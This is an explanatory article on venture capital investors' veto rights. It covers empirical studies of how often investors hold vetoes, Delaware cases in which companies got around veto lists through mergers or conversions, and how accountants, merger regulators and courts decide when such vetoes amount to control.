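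In 95% of rounds, a sufficiently successful public offering would automatically convert the investors' shares and end their special rights. The median contract required an offering price three times what the investors had paid per share. For the example company, that means $6 a share, or $60 million for the 10 million existing shares. If the company went public at $5 a share, the investor would have more than doubled its money but could still refuse to convert and keep its vetoes.

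Kaplan and Stromberg found that 79% of rounds also gave investors the right to make the company buy back their shares, typically after about five years. Most investors in their sample therefore had some power to initiate an exit as well as to block one, if the company could afford to pay.

### What changes in later rounds and later years

Bienz and Walz argue that German investors gave back operating rights as the relationship went on and acquired rights over their exit instead. The figures for exit rights are striking:

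| Investor's right | First round | Second round | Third round or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the founder join a sale (drag-along) | 31% | 44% | 69% |
| Join a sale that the founder has arranged (tag-along) | 40% | 58% | 80% |
| Buy the founder's shares before an outsider can | 57% | 77% | 90% |
| Replace the founder as manager | 12% | 22% | 39% |

A drag-along right matters particularly to an investor that has only a veto. If a buyer wants every share and the founders refuse to sell, a veto does not help, but a drag-along right lets the investor force the founders to sell at the same price it receives.

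The evidence that investors gave back operating vetoes is weaker. The share of rounds with a veto over the business plan fell from 52% in first rounds to 35% in third and later ones, but the later figure comes from only 37 rounds, and the fall is significant only at the 10% level. Vetoes over financial decisions also declined, from 70% to 56%. Bienz and Walz say investors also gave back the veto over the number of employees, but it was almost as common in third and later rounds (56%) as in first rounds (58%), and it was more common in second rounds than in first.

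Companies that reach a third round are survivors, and their contracts may have been different from the start. Bienz and Walz therefore repeated the comparison for survivors alone and found the same pattern. In regressions that controlled for other differences, later rounds still had fewer operating vetoes but showed no significant change in the vetoes that protect the investor's own position, such as those over dissolution and the capital structure.

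Founders did not necessarily become freer, because investors more often controlled the vote and the board in later rounds. Investors had a voting majority in 13% of first rounds and 54% of third and later rounds. Where a company had a separate board, they controlled it in 22% of first rounds and 63% of later ones. An investor that can choose most of the board has less need for a veto over the business plan, so a founder may escape that veto but face stricter supervision from the board.

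American investors gained power over time as well. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, venture investors always controlled the board in 27% of second rounds and 55% of fourth and later ones. More than a quarter of the later rounds involved renegotiating earlier terms. A company that needs more money has to return to investors, who can ask for changes, so the veto list a founder signs at the start may have changed three years later.

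German contracts also changed from year to year. The next table compares rounds completed by 1997 with those from the boom of 1998 to 2000 and from the years after it:

| Veto | 1990–1997 | 1998–2000 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital structure | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Financial decisions | 63% | 67% | 77% |
| Number of employees | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Business plan | 46% | 53% | 54% |
| Selling assets | 87% | 80% | 80% |

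Bienz and Walz conclude that German investors were learning from American practice. Most vetoes became more common during the boom, even though money was plentiful and founders could bargain harder. The investors' average stake also rose from 19% to 46% over the three periods, which partly explains the increase in vetoes that come automatically with 25% of the equity. But it can't directly explain the increase in vetoes over hiring and financial decisions.

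Learning could mean that investors discovered which terms worked, or just that they copied American forms, and the counts can't distinguish between the two. A copied clause that was drafted for Delaware may also work differently under another country's company law. *Can U.S. Venture Capital Contracts Be Transplanted into Europe?* (Enriques, Nigro and Tröger, 2026) examines that problem for Germany and Italy.

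The German comparison of short-term and long-term investors is probably misleading, because the two groups were largely making different kinds of investment. Investors who expected to stay for one to three years had more vetoes than those who expected to stay for seven to ten. For example, 67% of the short-term investors could veto changes in the number of employees, compared with 40% of the long-term investors. But 97% of the long-term investments involved debt, compared with 31% of the short-term ones, and the long-term investors had 12% of the votes on average, compared with 44% for the short-term investors. The difference in vetoes may have little to do with how long the investors planned to stay.

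### Careful choice or habit?

*Different Problem, Same Solution* (Bengtsson and Bernhardt, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that every item on a veto list responds to a danger in that particular company. Bengtsson and Bernhardt studied 4,561 American venture contracts involving 804 investors and 1,783 companies. They recorded which version of six terms each contract used: participation, liquidation preference, cumulative dividends, anti-dilution protection, redemption and pay-to-play. They then compared each contract with the same investor's earlier contracts with other companies.

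In 46% of cases, the new contract had exactly the same combination of six terms as one of the investor's previous five contracts. The figure was 54% for first-round contracts, where no older terms constrain the parties. A match with the most recent contract was much less common, at 10%.

A contract is more likely to match at least one of five others by chance than to match a particular one. Two contracts picked at random from the whole sample were about half as likely to match as an investor's last two, which implies a chance of roughly 5%. A contract would therefore match at least one of five random contracts at most 25% of the time. The actual figure was nearly twice that, so investors were reusing terms, though they usually had several favourite combinations rather than one.

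After controlling for 340 industries, a division fine enough to separate voice recognition from voice synthesis, Bengtsson and Bernhardt found that investors still tended to reuse the same contract terms. Funding the same kind of company each time therefore does not fully explain the reuse. Investors with at least ten deals averaged 1.7 investments for each combination of terms but only 1.3 for each industry, so they varied their contracts less than their industries.

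They think investors stick to terms whose consequences they already understand, and they compare this with how physicians prescribe. In research they cite, a physician's favourite antipsychotic made up 59% of his or her antipsychotic prescriptions on average, but different physicians had different favourites. Investors also picked up new terms from one another. For four of the six terms, an investor was more likely to adopt the term after working with investors who used it a lot.

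Local custom also influences contract terms. Bengtsson and Ravid (2009), in *Geography and Financial Contracts*, found that companies in California, especially in Silicon Valley, had significantly fewer investor-friendly cash-flow terms in their contracts. Kaplan and Stromberg likewise found that Californian contracts relied less on explicit performance targets for founders, and that contract style varied between venture firms.

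None of the six terms is a veto. The closest thing to a veto that Bengtsson and Bernhardt examined is a board seat, and they found a strong habit there too. An investor who had taken a seat in its last deal was 19 percentage points more likely to take one in the next. Investors could reuse veto lists even more habitually, because the lists are long, lawyers start from a standard form, and most of the items will never matter in a particular company. But founders may resist a veto over hiring more strongly than an obscure dividend term, which would make investors adapt the list more often. The 46% figure doesn't show which effect is stronger.

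A fund may have good reasons to reuse a list. If it has applied the same ten vetoes in 20 companies, it knows which requests to expect and how long its lawyers take to answer them. It may have thought hard about the list once and seen no reason to do so again. But an item's presence on such a list is weak evidence that anybody considered it for that particular company. Departures from the fund's usual terms are stronger evidence. If a fund normally requires consent for debt above $500,000 and one company's charter has a limit of $3 million, somebody probably asked for the change and had a reason.

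### Do the terms affect what happens to the company?

Cumming (2008), in *Contracts and Exits in Venture Capital Finance*, studied European investments and found that companies whose investors had stronger control rights were more likely to be acquired, and less likely to go public or be written off. Control may let investors push through sales that founders would resist, or investors may ask for more control when they already expect to sell. Bienz and Walz found that German contracts gave investors more exit rights if the investor's internal memorandum, written before the contract, predicted a sale to another company. Cumming still found the link after trying to account for exits that investors had planned, but investors may have had expectations that they never wrote down.

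Investors could bring about an acquisition through control rights that include board seats and the power to replace a founder, but hardly through a veto alone. A veto could still help indirectly, for example if an investor used it to block new funding until the founders agreed to look for a buyer.

The effect of any contract term is hard to isolate because investors and founders choose each other. If the best investors choose the most promising companies and also insist on the toughest contracts, tough contracts will be associated with success even if they do some harm. In *Venture Capital Contracts*, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2022) modelled how the two sides search for each other to separate the effects of the terms from those of who chose whom. They estimated that investors use their bargaining power to get terms more favourable to themselves than those that would maximise the company's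 value. Founders could still gain from working with a better investor, because the investor added more value than its terms took away.

That estimate depends on the model being roughly right about how investors and founders meet and bargain. It also concerns terms such as the investor's share of the equity and its board seats, so it doesn't show whether, for example, a veto over borrowing makes a company more or less valuable. It is still evidence against assuming that a common term must be good for both sides.

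There is more direct evidence of what the power to block a sale is worth, but it mostly concerns the founders' power. Suppose a buyer offers $4 million for the example company. The founders and staff have 75% of the votes but would get nothing, because the investor's preference entitles it to the whole amount. The investor could offer them $400,000 to approve the deal and keep $3.6 million. *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) studied sales of Silicon Valley companies and found that common shareholders sometimes received money before the investors had recovered their full preference. The amounts tended to be small, and such payments were more likely when the company's governance gave common shareholders more power to hold up the sale.

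The small sums suggest that consent often costs little, perhaps because founders who would gain nothing from the sale may still want a job with the buyer or a good reputation with investors. A venture fund with a veto might be able to charge more, because it usually has other investments and can wait longer than a company that is short of cash.

### How often do investors refuse?

The contract studies provide little evidence of how investors use their vetoes. Bienz and Walz found that 69% of rounds gave the investor a veto over certain financial decisions, but they could not see how many managers asked for consent, how long they waited or what answer they got. Even a complete record of requests would omit the proposals that managers dropped because they expected a refusal.

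Court cases and founders' memoirs are poor evidence of how vetoes are typically used, because people are more likely to record a dramatic refusal than a routine approval. One founder described paying for a corporate investor's consent in 1994, which shows that a veto can be expensive, but not how often it is.

To learn more, a researcher would need records of each proposal as managers first made it, the investor's response and what the company eventually did. Loan amounts might be easier evidence to collect. If many companies with a $1 million debt limit borrowed $950,000 and very few borrowed $1.05 million, the limit would probably be affecting their decisions, even if no investor had ever refused a request. This pattern would not show whether the companies were better off with the smaller loans.

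## What happens when a company acts without consent or finds a way round the list?

A veto gives little protection if the company can ignore it or reach the same result by a route the list doesn't mention. Delaware courts have heard disputes over such actions for decades, and the companies have often won.

One reason is that courts will not presume or imply any right that distinguishes preferred stock from common stock. Such a right must be "expressly and clearly stated", as Chief Justice Veasey wrote in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998). Lawyers often call this strict construction, a term Veasey disapproved of. It can mislead, because a judge doesn't have to choose the narrowest meaning of clear words. But an investor who relies on the general purpose of a clause will usually lose if the words don't cover what the company did.

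If a provision is hopelessly ambiguous and the company is responsible for the wording, a court will prefer the meaning that a reasonable investor would have expected. This may seldom help venture investors, because they usually negotiate the wording themselves.

### Changing the stock through a merger

The class vote stops the example company's founders from amending the charter to remove the investor's $5 million preference. But the board could merge the company with a new, empty subsidiary on terms that turn each preferred share into one common share. The merger statute doesn't require a class vote, so the founders could approve the merger with their 75%. If someone then bought the company for $6 million, the investor would receive $1.5 million instead of $5 million.

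The investor could sue the directors for treating it unfairly, but its vote on charter amendments might not help. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, a company that follows one section of the corporation statute need not also satisfy another section that leads to the same result.

In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, Chancellor Allen (1989) applied this doctrine to preferred stock with negotiated vetoes. Chris-Craft's subsidiary BHC held all the Series B preferred shares of Warner Communications. One clause required a two-thirds vote of the preferred to "alter or change" its rights in a way that hurt its holders. Another required a two-thirds vote of the Series B for any charter amendment that hurt that series. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to acquire the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would force BHC to exchange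 its shares for new Time preferred stock, and Warner conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that this would hurt BHC.

Allen ruled that BHC had no separate vote. The merger would lead to an amendment of Warner's charter, but he regarded the amendment as a formality to remove stock that no longer existed. The harm came from the exchange of shares, which the merger statute allowed without any amendment.

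The clause on changes to rights was harder to dismiss, because it didn't mention the charter. But Allen noticed that its words closely followed the statute on charter amendments, and that the drafters had dealt with mergers in a separate clause. The merger clause gave BHC a vote only if other shares would rank ahead of the stock it received. BHC would receive new Time preferred stock that ranked first, so the protection it had bargained for didn't cover this merger.

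Nine years later, Avatex, the company in Veasey's case, tried a merger with no outside buyer. It created a subsidiary, Xetava, and planned to merge into it and rename it Avatex. The preferred shareholders would receive about 73% of the new common stock and the common shareholders about 27%. The preferred shareholders alleged that Avatex was in such poor condition that their stock accounted for all of the company's value. If so, the merger would have given more than a quarter of the company to common shareholders whose stock was worthless.

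Avatex's First Series preferred stockholders could veto any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The trial court followed Warner and ruled for the company, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed because of those six words. Avatex argued that they covered only a merger in which Avatex survived with an amended charter. Veasey replied that neither company's charter survives a consolidation, because the two companies combine into a new one, so the drafters must have meant to cover the disappearance of a charter as well. The merger would make Avatex's charter a legal nullity, which amounted to repealing it.

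The six words predate Warner, having been in force since March 1983. In 1997, a federal court in California had read nearly identical words the other way, but Veasey's opinion settled their meaning for Delaware and gave drafters a choice. A veto over amendments alone does not cover mergers. Adding the six words extends it to a merger that amends or repeals the charter and hurts the preferred. A veto over every merger is broader still. The words "or otherwise" are a poor substitute for "merger". In a 1992 case, *Sullivan Money Management v. FLS Holdings*, the court held that a veto over changes "by amendment … or otherwise" did not cover a merger that paid off the preferred in cash.

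### A merger planned around the veto

Juniper Financial, a credit card company, adopted its charter after the Avatex decision, but its early investors' vetoes lacked the six words. One of those investors, the venture firm Benchmark, had put $25 million into the first two series of preferred stock. A Canadian bank, CIBC, later invested $145 million and took control. The charter required a vote of the early investors before Juniper could "authorize or issue" stock ranking equal to or above theirs, and a vote of each early series before Juniper could materially worsen that series' rights.

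By early 2002 Juniper needed more capital, and apparently only CIBC would provide it. According to Vice Chancellor Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, Juniper first considered amending its charter to create another senior series. It switched to a merger when it realised that the early investors could use their vetoes to stop the amendment. A new subsidiary would merge into Juniper, whose charter would change in the process, and CIBC would then pay $50 million for the new senior stock. The early investors would end up with much less:

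| Early investors' position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total liquidation preference | about $115 million | $15 million |
| Share of the equity | about 29% | about 7% |
| Dividend per Series A share | $0.107 | $0.021 |
| Dividend per Series B share | $0.23 | $0.03 |

Benchmark asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the deal until a trial. Noble concluded that Benchmark was unlikely to win either of its arguments against the merger. The veto over changes to rights used language close to the statute on amendments, as in Warner. The veto over senior stock did not, and Benchmark argued that it applied however Juniper created the stock. Noble called this argument "appealing and rational" but rejected it, because general language about charter changes does not cover a merger unless the drafters make that clear. He wrote that they should have known this because the Avatex decision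 had already explained how to make it clear.

Juniper's charter contained a veto over mergers, but it covered only a merger of Juniper "into" another corporation. Here the subsidiary merged into Juniper.

The ruling goes further than Warner. In Warner, Time was buying a real business, and BHC had to argue that exchanging its shares counted as changing its rights. Juniper was about to authorise senior stock without a vote, which its charter forbade. Noble had to decide the day before the planned merger, so he was estimating Benchmark's chances rather than giving a final judgment after a trial. Even so, Business Law Today describes the danger to investors as "being Benchmarked" and warns that leaving out a phrase such as "including by merger or otherwise" could make the whole veto list inapplicable.

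Juniper had a serious argument against enforcing the vetoes. It predicted that without the $50 million it would miss its regulators' capital standard at the end of July and probably end in liquidation. Benchmark did not seriously dispute that the early investors would then get essentially nothing. If its veto had held, Benchmark could have demanded a high price for consenting to a rescue that only CIBC would fund. But CIBC knew about the vetoes when it invested and had negotiated over them at length. Enforcing them might only have forced CIBC to offer the early investors more than 7%.

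### Removing the stock before removing the veto

Mary's Gone Crackers, a maker of organic and gluten-free baked goods, escaped its veto list without a merger. Its Series B preferred shareholders could veto twelve kinds of action, "whether by merger, recapitalization or otherwise", including any charter amendment and any action that changed the Series B's rights. But the charter also let holders of 51% of all the preferred stock, Series A and B together, convert all of it into common stock.

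In February 2012 the company asked for this conversion, but only from preferred shareholders who had indicated they would support it. It did not ask Greenmont, a fund whose 7.4 million shares gave it a majority of the Series B. The company obtained its 51% on 17 February, and later that day the board voted to amend the charter and remove the provisions on preferred stock. Greenmont sued three days later.

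In *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc* (2012), Vice Chancellor Parsons upheld both the conversion and the charter amendment that followed. The terms of the Series B stock already allowed conversion, so converting the shares did not "alter or change" those terms. The veto over charter amendments lasted only while Series B shares were outstanding, and none were by the time the board acted. Greenmont argued that the two steps should be considered together, but Parsons considered each separately, as the court had in *Warner*.

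He also noted that the list required Series B consent for one decision that the charter covered elsewhere, an increase in the authorised common stock, but not for conversion. This suggested that the drafters meant to leave conversion out. Parsons accepted that Greenmont's interpretation made sense, but he thought the plain words ruled it out.

The outcome fits poorly with the purpose of a series veto. The Series A apparently held most of the preferred stock and had few special rights, so it could end the Series B's vetoes while losing little itself. But the charter already stated the 51% rule when Greenmont bought its stock. A drafter could have prevented the problem by adding automatic conversion to the veto list, or by requiring a separate vote of each series before its own shares convert.

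The example company's first investor faces this danger after the second financing, when the new investor holds 61.5% of the preferred. If each investor has its own list, but a simple majority of all the preferred can convert every preferred share, the second investor could remove both lists by voting to convert. It would lose its own preference too, so it would normally have no reason to do this unless the founders promised it new preferred stock afterwards.

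### A new parent company

In 2019, NRC Group planned a merger that would convert its preferred stock into common stock of a new holding company. SBTS, a preferred shareholder, argued that this effectively amended the terms of its stock and so required a class vote. The company replied that the merger would leave its own charter unchanged. Jones Day, which represented the company, reports in *NRCG obtains summary judgment on merger-related claims brought by preferred stockholder* (2019) that a vice chancellor agreed and ruled for the company from the bench. It also quotes the judge's praise for a legal analysis that was "technical and formal".

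Avatex's charter disappeared in its merger, whereas NRC's would have survived with nobody from the old preferred class left to benefit from it. A clause that depends on a change to the charter may therefore miss this kind of merger even if it contains the six words. The cases suggest roughly how far each kind of veto reaches:

| Veto over | Harmful charter amendment | Merger that replaces or rewrites the charter | Merger that moves shareholders to a new parent | Conversion the charter already allows |
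|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, alteration or repeal | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Any merger involving the company | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A careful investor therefore wants more than one of these clauses. The NVCA list has separate vetoes over charter changes and mergers, and NVCA cites Benchmark and SBTS to explain why the merger veto is so broad. The list's opening words also forbid the company to carry out any listed act "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger" or several other named routes, ending with "or otherwise". Because these words apply to the whole list, they would cover a merger that authorised new senior stock, as Juniper's did.

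The named routes include waiver, reclassification of shares, a move to another jurisdiction and statutory conversion, which changes a company into another kind of entity or moves its legal home. Several of these are recent additions, according to Baker Donelson. Naming a route can affect whether the veto applies. In 2024 the Delaware courts held that a supermajority vote in the charter of The Trade Desk, a listed company, did not apply to its planned conversion, under a clause worded much like Warner's.

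The opening words cover how a company carries out a listed act. They probably wouldn't have helped Greenmont, because its list didn't include the act in dispute.

### Cancelling the act or paying for it

An investor who learns of a breach in time can ask a court for an injunction. The investor must show that it has a reasonable probability of winning, that money could not repair the harm, and that the injunction would do more good than harm. An injunction is difficult to get if the company acts first and tells the investor afterwards, so an investor has good reason to ask for advance notice of listed actions as well as a veto.

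If a company acts without a consent required by its charter, NVCA notes that the investor can argue the act is void or voidable. A void act never had any legal effect, while a voidable act stands unless a court sets it aside, and the court can weigh the consequences first. If the veto is only in a contract, the company has committed an ordinary breach, for which the usual remedy is damages.

A court will not always cancel a transaction that breaches a charter veto. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), ION had issued promissory notes without the consent of its preferred stockholder, which its charter required. According to the NVCA, the court refused to cancel the notes because money could compensate the investor and cancellation might have made the company insolvent.

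Suppose the example company borrows $3 million in breach of its $1 million debt limit and spends the money on a new product. If a court cancelled the loan, the lender would presumably demand its money back at once, and the company might fail. The investor could then be worse off than if it had never sued. If the loan stands, the court has to decide how much the investor's lost chance to refuse was worth. The investor might have consented for $100,000 or refused at any price, and it has an incentive to say it would have refused. A company that expects to pay only modest damages can borrow without asking and treat the damages as the price of consent.

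Drafters responded with wording that makes an unapproved act "null and void ab initio" (void from the beginning). The model charter offers this wording as an option, and NVCA cites two later cases in which similar language prevented the court from weighing the consequences. In *Southpaw v. Roma Restaurant Holdings* (2018), a shareholders' agreement made transfers void if the new holder had not signed up to it, and the court refused to consider fairness-based defences. In *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the word "void" in an LLC agreement made forbidden transfers of ownership interests "incurably void". The usual defences did not apply, so a forbidden transfer would be void even if, for example, the objecting side had known about it and gone along with it.

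Both cases concerned ownership interests, whose holders can be expected to know the company's rules, so they are weaker authority for cancelling a loan from an outside bank, which was the problem in Fletcher. A court might hesitate to let a borrower's charter cancel the claim of a lender who lent in good faith.

Voidness can also harm people who did nothing wrong. If the example company's second financing breached the first investor's veto, and the charter made the new shares void, the second investor would have paid and received nothing. Any later decision that passed only with the second investor's votes would also be in doubt. The first investor might discover the breach years later, just before a sale, when a threat to challenge those shares would be worth far more than its consent would have been at the time of the financing.

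### Repairing a defective act

Delaware law provides two ways to correct such mistakes. Under section 204 of its corporation statute, a company can ratify a defective act by approving it again properly, which makes it valid from the original date. Under section 205, the Court of Chancery can validate the act instead. The Supreme Court noted in Holifield that these mechanisms exist even for acts that are otherwise void, and that LLCs have a similar one.

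Ratification generally needs the vote that the original act required, so the company can't normally use section 204 to escape a veto and has to ask the investor it failed to ask. The procedure is most useful when the company failed to get consent by mistake and nobody objects to the act itself.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Almond v Glenhill Advisors* shows how useful validation can be. Glenhill, an investor, had put $15 million into a struggling company and held 92.8% of its equity. In 2010 the company carried out a 50-to-1 reverse split of its common and preferred stock, replacing every 50 shares with one. The split and the later conversion of the preferred stock were legally defective. After a successful sale of the company, two former shareholders used the defects to claim more of the proceeds, although they never said the price was unfair. The court validated the split and the conversion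 in 2018, finding that every fairness factor in the statute favoured doing so.

A company that misses a required class vote, even unintentionally, can leave the validity of a large number of shares in doubt. Boxed, an online retailer, went public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company formed to acquire a private business. The SPAC had to authorise more Class A common stock for the merger, and in 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery indicated that Class A shareholders had probably been entitled to a separate vote on the increase. McDermott Will & Emery's *Delaware Court Ruling Creates New Obstacle for Former SPACs* advised other companies that had gone public this way to check whether they needed court-approved ratification.

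### Would a general ban on evasion work better?

An investor could try to guard against unforeseen manoeuvres with a "no impairment" clause, which forbids the company to get round the charter's specific terms. In 2020, NVCA wrote that it was not uncommon for investors' lawyers to include one in their drafts. The 2023 edition no longer contains that remark. NVCA deliberately left the clause out of the model charter in both editions.

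NVCA argues that Delaware courts read these clauses narrowly anyway, and that a vague prohibition gives disgruntled minority investors an excuse to sue. It would rather draft the specific vetoes carefully. Veasey's opinion gives some support to that view by citing with approval a 1954 article by the law professor Richard Buxbaum, who thought courts were right to stop policing preferred stock for fairness.

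Careful drafting often fails against a determined company, though, because the company needs to find only one route that the drafters missed. The Mary's Gone Crackers charter had twelve vetoes and mentioned mergers twice, and the company still found a way round them. A general clause would at least let a court ask why Juniper chose a merger, and the record showed that Juniper wanted to avoid a vote it might lose.

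Juniper's charter also shows the problem with vague language. It allowed CIBC to waive some of the early investors' vetoes unless this would diminish their "financial or economic rights". Benchmark argued that these words ruled out a waiver, while Juniper and CIBC argued that CIBC could waive everything except the vote on the reduced liquidation preference. A broad reading of the exception would have made the power to waive nearly useless, because almost any financing affects existing investors' economic position, but a narrow reading would have given those investors little protection. A company that needs money within two weeks cannot wait for a court to decide which reading is correct.

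Delaware contracts already contain one general standard, the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Courts use it to supply terms that the parties would clearly have agreed on if they had thought of the problem. It cannot override an express term, and courts are reluctant to use it to give an investor protection that it failed to negotiate. This makes the known manoeuvres the hardest to challenge under the covenant. After Warner and Avatex, leaving mergers off a veto list looks more like a choice than an oversight, and Greenmont's opponents were using an express power, which the covenant cannot override.

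The covenant should help more against a trick that nobody foresaw. Suppose a debt limit applies to the borrowing shown in each quarter's accounts, and the company borrows $3 million on the first day of every quarter and repays it on the last. An investor could plausibly argue that neither side would have agreed to a limit that worked this way. Neither Avatex nor Benchmark tested an argument based on the covenant. One group of Avatex shareholders had pleaded one, but it wasn't part of the appeal, and the Benchmark opinion does not mention good faith.

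Directors' duties provide another general standard, so an investor who loses on the wording of its veto may still have a case against the directors. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors may not change the bylaws for an inequitable purpose, even if the statute allows the change. Veasey expressly left open whether that principle applied to the Avatex merger. Benchmark also accused Juniper's directors of breaching their duties but did not rely on those claims when it sought the injunction.

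### Outsiders who check for consent

The company's lawyers may prevent a breach before any court is involved. In a financing, they often give the new investors a formal opinion that the company has properly authorised and issued the shares. A law firm that signs such an opinion risks its reputation and possibly its money, so it wants to see the charter and the signed consents first. If a consent is missing, the firm can refuse to sign, and the deal may not close.

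NVCA has a further reason to avoid no-impairment clauses. It says that if a deal changes the preferred stock's anti-dilution or conversion rights and the charter contains such a clause, some law firms will not give an opinion on the shareholders' approval and will assume that the company has complied with the clause. A lawyer can check whether a majority of the preferred stock signed a consent, but can't easily certify that nothing in a deal "circumvents" anything. Adding a general standard could therefore weaken legal opinions as a check on the specific vetoes.

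Buyers and lenders have their own reasons to ask for proof of consent, because without consent the buyer's shares may not exist and the borrower may have no authority to borrow. They can read a veto list in the charter, but they may not be able to see one in a shareholders' agreement. They have more to lose, and so more reason to check, if the charter declares acts without consent "null and void". After Fletcher, a lender could worry somewhat less about a missing consent if the charter lacked those words.

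Outsiders mainly check for consents that the law clearly requires. They have no particular reason to protect an early investor from a lawful manoeuvre, and in Juniper's case CIBC, the outsider providing the money, stood to gain from it. Some actions on the list also involve no outsider who has a reason to object. If the example company's board pays an unapproved dividend, most of the money goes to the founders and staff, who are unlikely to ask whether the investor consented.

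## When does a list of vetoes amount to running the company?

An investor whose approval is required for the budget, every large contract and every senior appointment may be running much of a company while owning a small part of it. Accountants, merger regulators and company-law judges have to decide when that happens. Their answers can determine which owner reports the company's sales as its own, whether a deal needs a regulator's clearance, and whether the veto list is valid.

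### Protective and participating rights

A company normally consolidates any business in which it holds most of the votes, which means adding all of that business's sales, assets and debts to its own. Suppose a 60:40 joint venture has sales of $100 million and a profit of $10 million. If the larger partner consolidates, it reports the full $100 million of sales and shows separately that $4 million of the profit belongs to the other partner. If the smaller partner's vetoes are strong enough to prevent consolidation, the larger partner usually reports just its $6 million share of the profit, on a single line. The venture's debts then stay off the larger partner's balance sheet, which some companies would welcome.

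The American rules, in Topic 810 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's codification, distinguish participating rights from protective rights. Only participating rights let a minority owner block or take part in significant decisions made in the ordinary course of business. Vetoes over charter changes, share issues, bankruptcy, self-dealing by the majority owner and unusual purchases or sales of assets are protective. The main participating rights cover choosing managers and setting their pay, and making operating and capital decisions, including budgets. Either of these participating rights can prevent the majority owner from consolidating the company, even if the minority owner cannot propose a manager or a budget itself.

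The right also has to be substantive. In many joint ventures, if the parties can't agree on a budget, last year's budget carries over with an increase for inflation. A budget veto then gives its holder little power in a mature business whose costs barely change, but much more in a young company that needs to double its spending. Vetoes over minor matters, such as the company's name or choice of auditor, aren't substantive.

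Most countries outside the United States use international accounting standards. Under one of these, IFRS 10, an owner has power over a business only if it can currently direct the business's "relevant activities", those that significantly affect its returns. Protective rights concern fundamental changes or exceptional circumstances, so they don't give their holder that power or prevent someone else from having it. The standard's examples include a minority owner's right to approve new shares or debt, or capital spending beyond what the ordinary business requires.

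A companion standard, IFRS 11, defines joint control as the contractually agreed sharing of control. Joint control exists only when decisions about the relevant activities require the unanimous consent of the parties sharing control. A partner that can veto only a winding-up or the issue of new shares therefore doesn't have joint control, even if those vetoes are valuable.

### Control for merger regulators

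A company that acquires control of another, alone or jointly, may need the European Commission's clearance if the businesses are large enough. In its notice on merger jurisdiction, the European Commission (2008) defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence, and says that the power to block strategic decisions can be enough.

The Commission doesn't treat vetoes over changes to the company's statutes, its capital, or its sale or liquidation as conferring joint control, because minority shareholders normally have these to protect their investment. Vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior management typically do confer joint control. One of these may be enough, whether or not the holder intends to use it.

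Whether a veto confers joint control also depends on its details. A veto over the business plan can be enough by itself if the plan is detailed, but not if it contains only general declarations. For a veto over investments, the Commission looks at the spending threshold and at how much investment matters in the industry. If a mining venture normally spends $20 million a year on equipment, a veto over any purchase above $1 million gives a partner a regular say in the business. A veto that starts at $200 million is closer to ordinary protection. In an industry that depends on innovation, a veto over new product lines or the choice of technology may also count.

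Under this test, a shareholder can have sole control without being able to start anything. The Commission calls this negative sole control, and it arises when only one shareholder can veto strategic decisions and nobody can impose them. If the example investor could veto the budget, and the other 75% of the votes were scattered among founders and staff who did not act together, the investor might have sole control with a quarter of the shares. (The company is far too small for the Commission to take an interest.)

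A casting vote for one partner normally rules out joint control, unless that partner can use it only after several attempts at reconciliation or using it triggers an expensive put option. BioAmber's agreement with Mitsui had an obstacle of each kind, with a 60-day wait over budgets and a put option over construction costs. Under the European test, the question would be how much these obstacles restrained BioAmber. Sixty days is a short wait for a company that can plan its budget early, but the put option could have been a serious deterrent.

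The Commission also recognises joint control without any written veto. For example, a majority owner that is only a financial investor may be unable to overrule a minority partner because it depends on that partner's know-how to run the business.

When deciding whether an investment is passive, the U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission similarly distinguishes rights to manage or direct a company from the limited rights an investor needs to protect its investment (Chum, 2024, *What FERC's Disclosure Demands Mean For Cos., Investors*).

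### Eighteen decisions at Moelis

Accountants and merger regulators take a veto list as given and consider its effects, but in company law the question is whether a board may agree to one at all. The leading American dispute concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank that Ken Moelis founded in 2007 and took public in 2014. The day before it went public, the bank signed an agreement that required his prior approval for 18 categories of decision, according to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*.

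The list included appointing and removing executives, borrowing, issuing stock, paying dividends and entering new lines of business. It also covered the annual budget, the business plan, mergers, bankruptcy, and material contracts and lawsuits. Even changing the company's name or fiscal year needed his approval, according to Paul Hastings' *Delaware Chancery Court Invalidates Moelis Shareholder Agreement*. Other clauses let him select a majority of the directors and decide the make-up of every board committee.

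When the company went public, Moelis had 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). By the time of the ruling he had about 40.4% of the votes and 6.5% of the equity, according to a legal memo on Publicnow, but he still had the vetoes. A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023.

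The fund relied on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Moelis's rights were in neither. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for the fund after asking two questions, according to LexBlog. The first was whether the agreement was an internal governance arrangement or an ordinary commercial contract. Lenders also restrict boards, but their restrictions protect a loan, and a company can usually end them by repaying it. The bank's agreement was with its controlling shareholder, served no separate commercial deal in Laster's view, and gave the bank no right to terminate it.

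The second question was whether the agreement substantially removed the directors' duty to use their own best judgment in managing the company. Laster found that it did, because the 18 categories covered "virtually everything that the Board can do". He did not decide whether any single veto, or a shorter list, would have been valid. He also struck down the clause on committees and three clauses on the board's composition. According to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Moelis kept the right to designate candidates for the board, and the bank still had to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected.

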